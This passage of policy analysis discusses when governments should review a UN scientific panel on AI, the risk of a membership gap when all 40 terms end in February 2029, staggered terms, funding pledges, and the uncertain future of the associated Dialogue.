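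If the review takes place early in the session, governments will judge the Panel only a few months after its first comprehensive report, which is too soon for many laws to be based on it. Governments could reasonably look at whether officials read the report, whether outside reviewers upheld its main findings, and whether the Panel published its budget, rules and list of donors. A review in the summer of 2028 could also consider a second comprehensive report.

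Waiting risks a gap in membership, because all 40 members' terms end on 11 February 2029. In the first round, the UN took 20 weeks from opening the call for candidates to appointing the members. To avoid a gap at the same pace, it would have to open the next call by about 24 September 2028, within weeks of the session's end. A decision in the session's last days would leave almost no time to improve the selection rules or find money for the new term.

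New members appointed in February 2029 would face the same rush as the first group, with perhaps a few months to write a report for that year's Dialogue. The General Assembly could avoid this by extending the terms of half the present members by a year. Those members could begin the 2029 report in the autumn of 2028, and the new members could join them partway through.

The Dialogue's future is less certain than the Panel's. The resolution provides for governments to meet every year but sets locations only for 2026 and 2027, so the mandate may cover just one more meeting. If governments do not settle this in time, the Panel could finish its 2028 report with no Dialogue at which to present it. The co-chairs could still brief the General Assembly, but companies and civil society groups would lose their formal role in the discussion.

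A single government probably could not end the Panel by objecting, because the General Assembly can decide by vote, as it did when it appointed the members. Overcoming an objection would be easier than replacing donors who left because they did not know whether the Panel would exist in 2029. Governments that want the Panel to continue could pledge several years of funding now, on condition that the Assembly renews its mandate.
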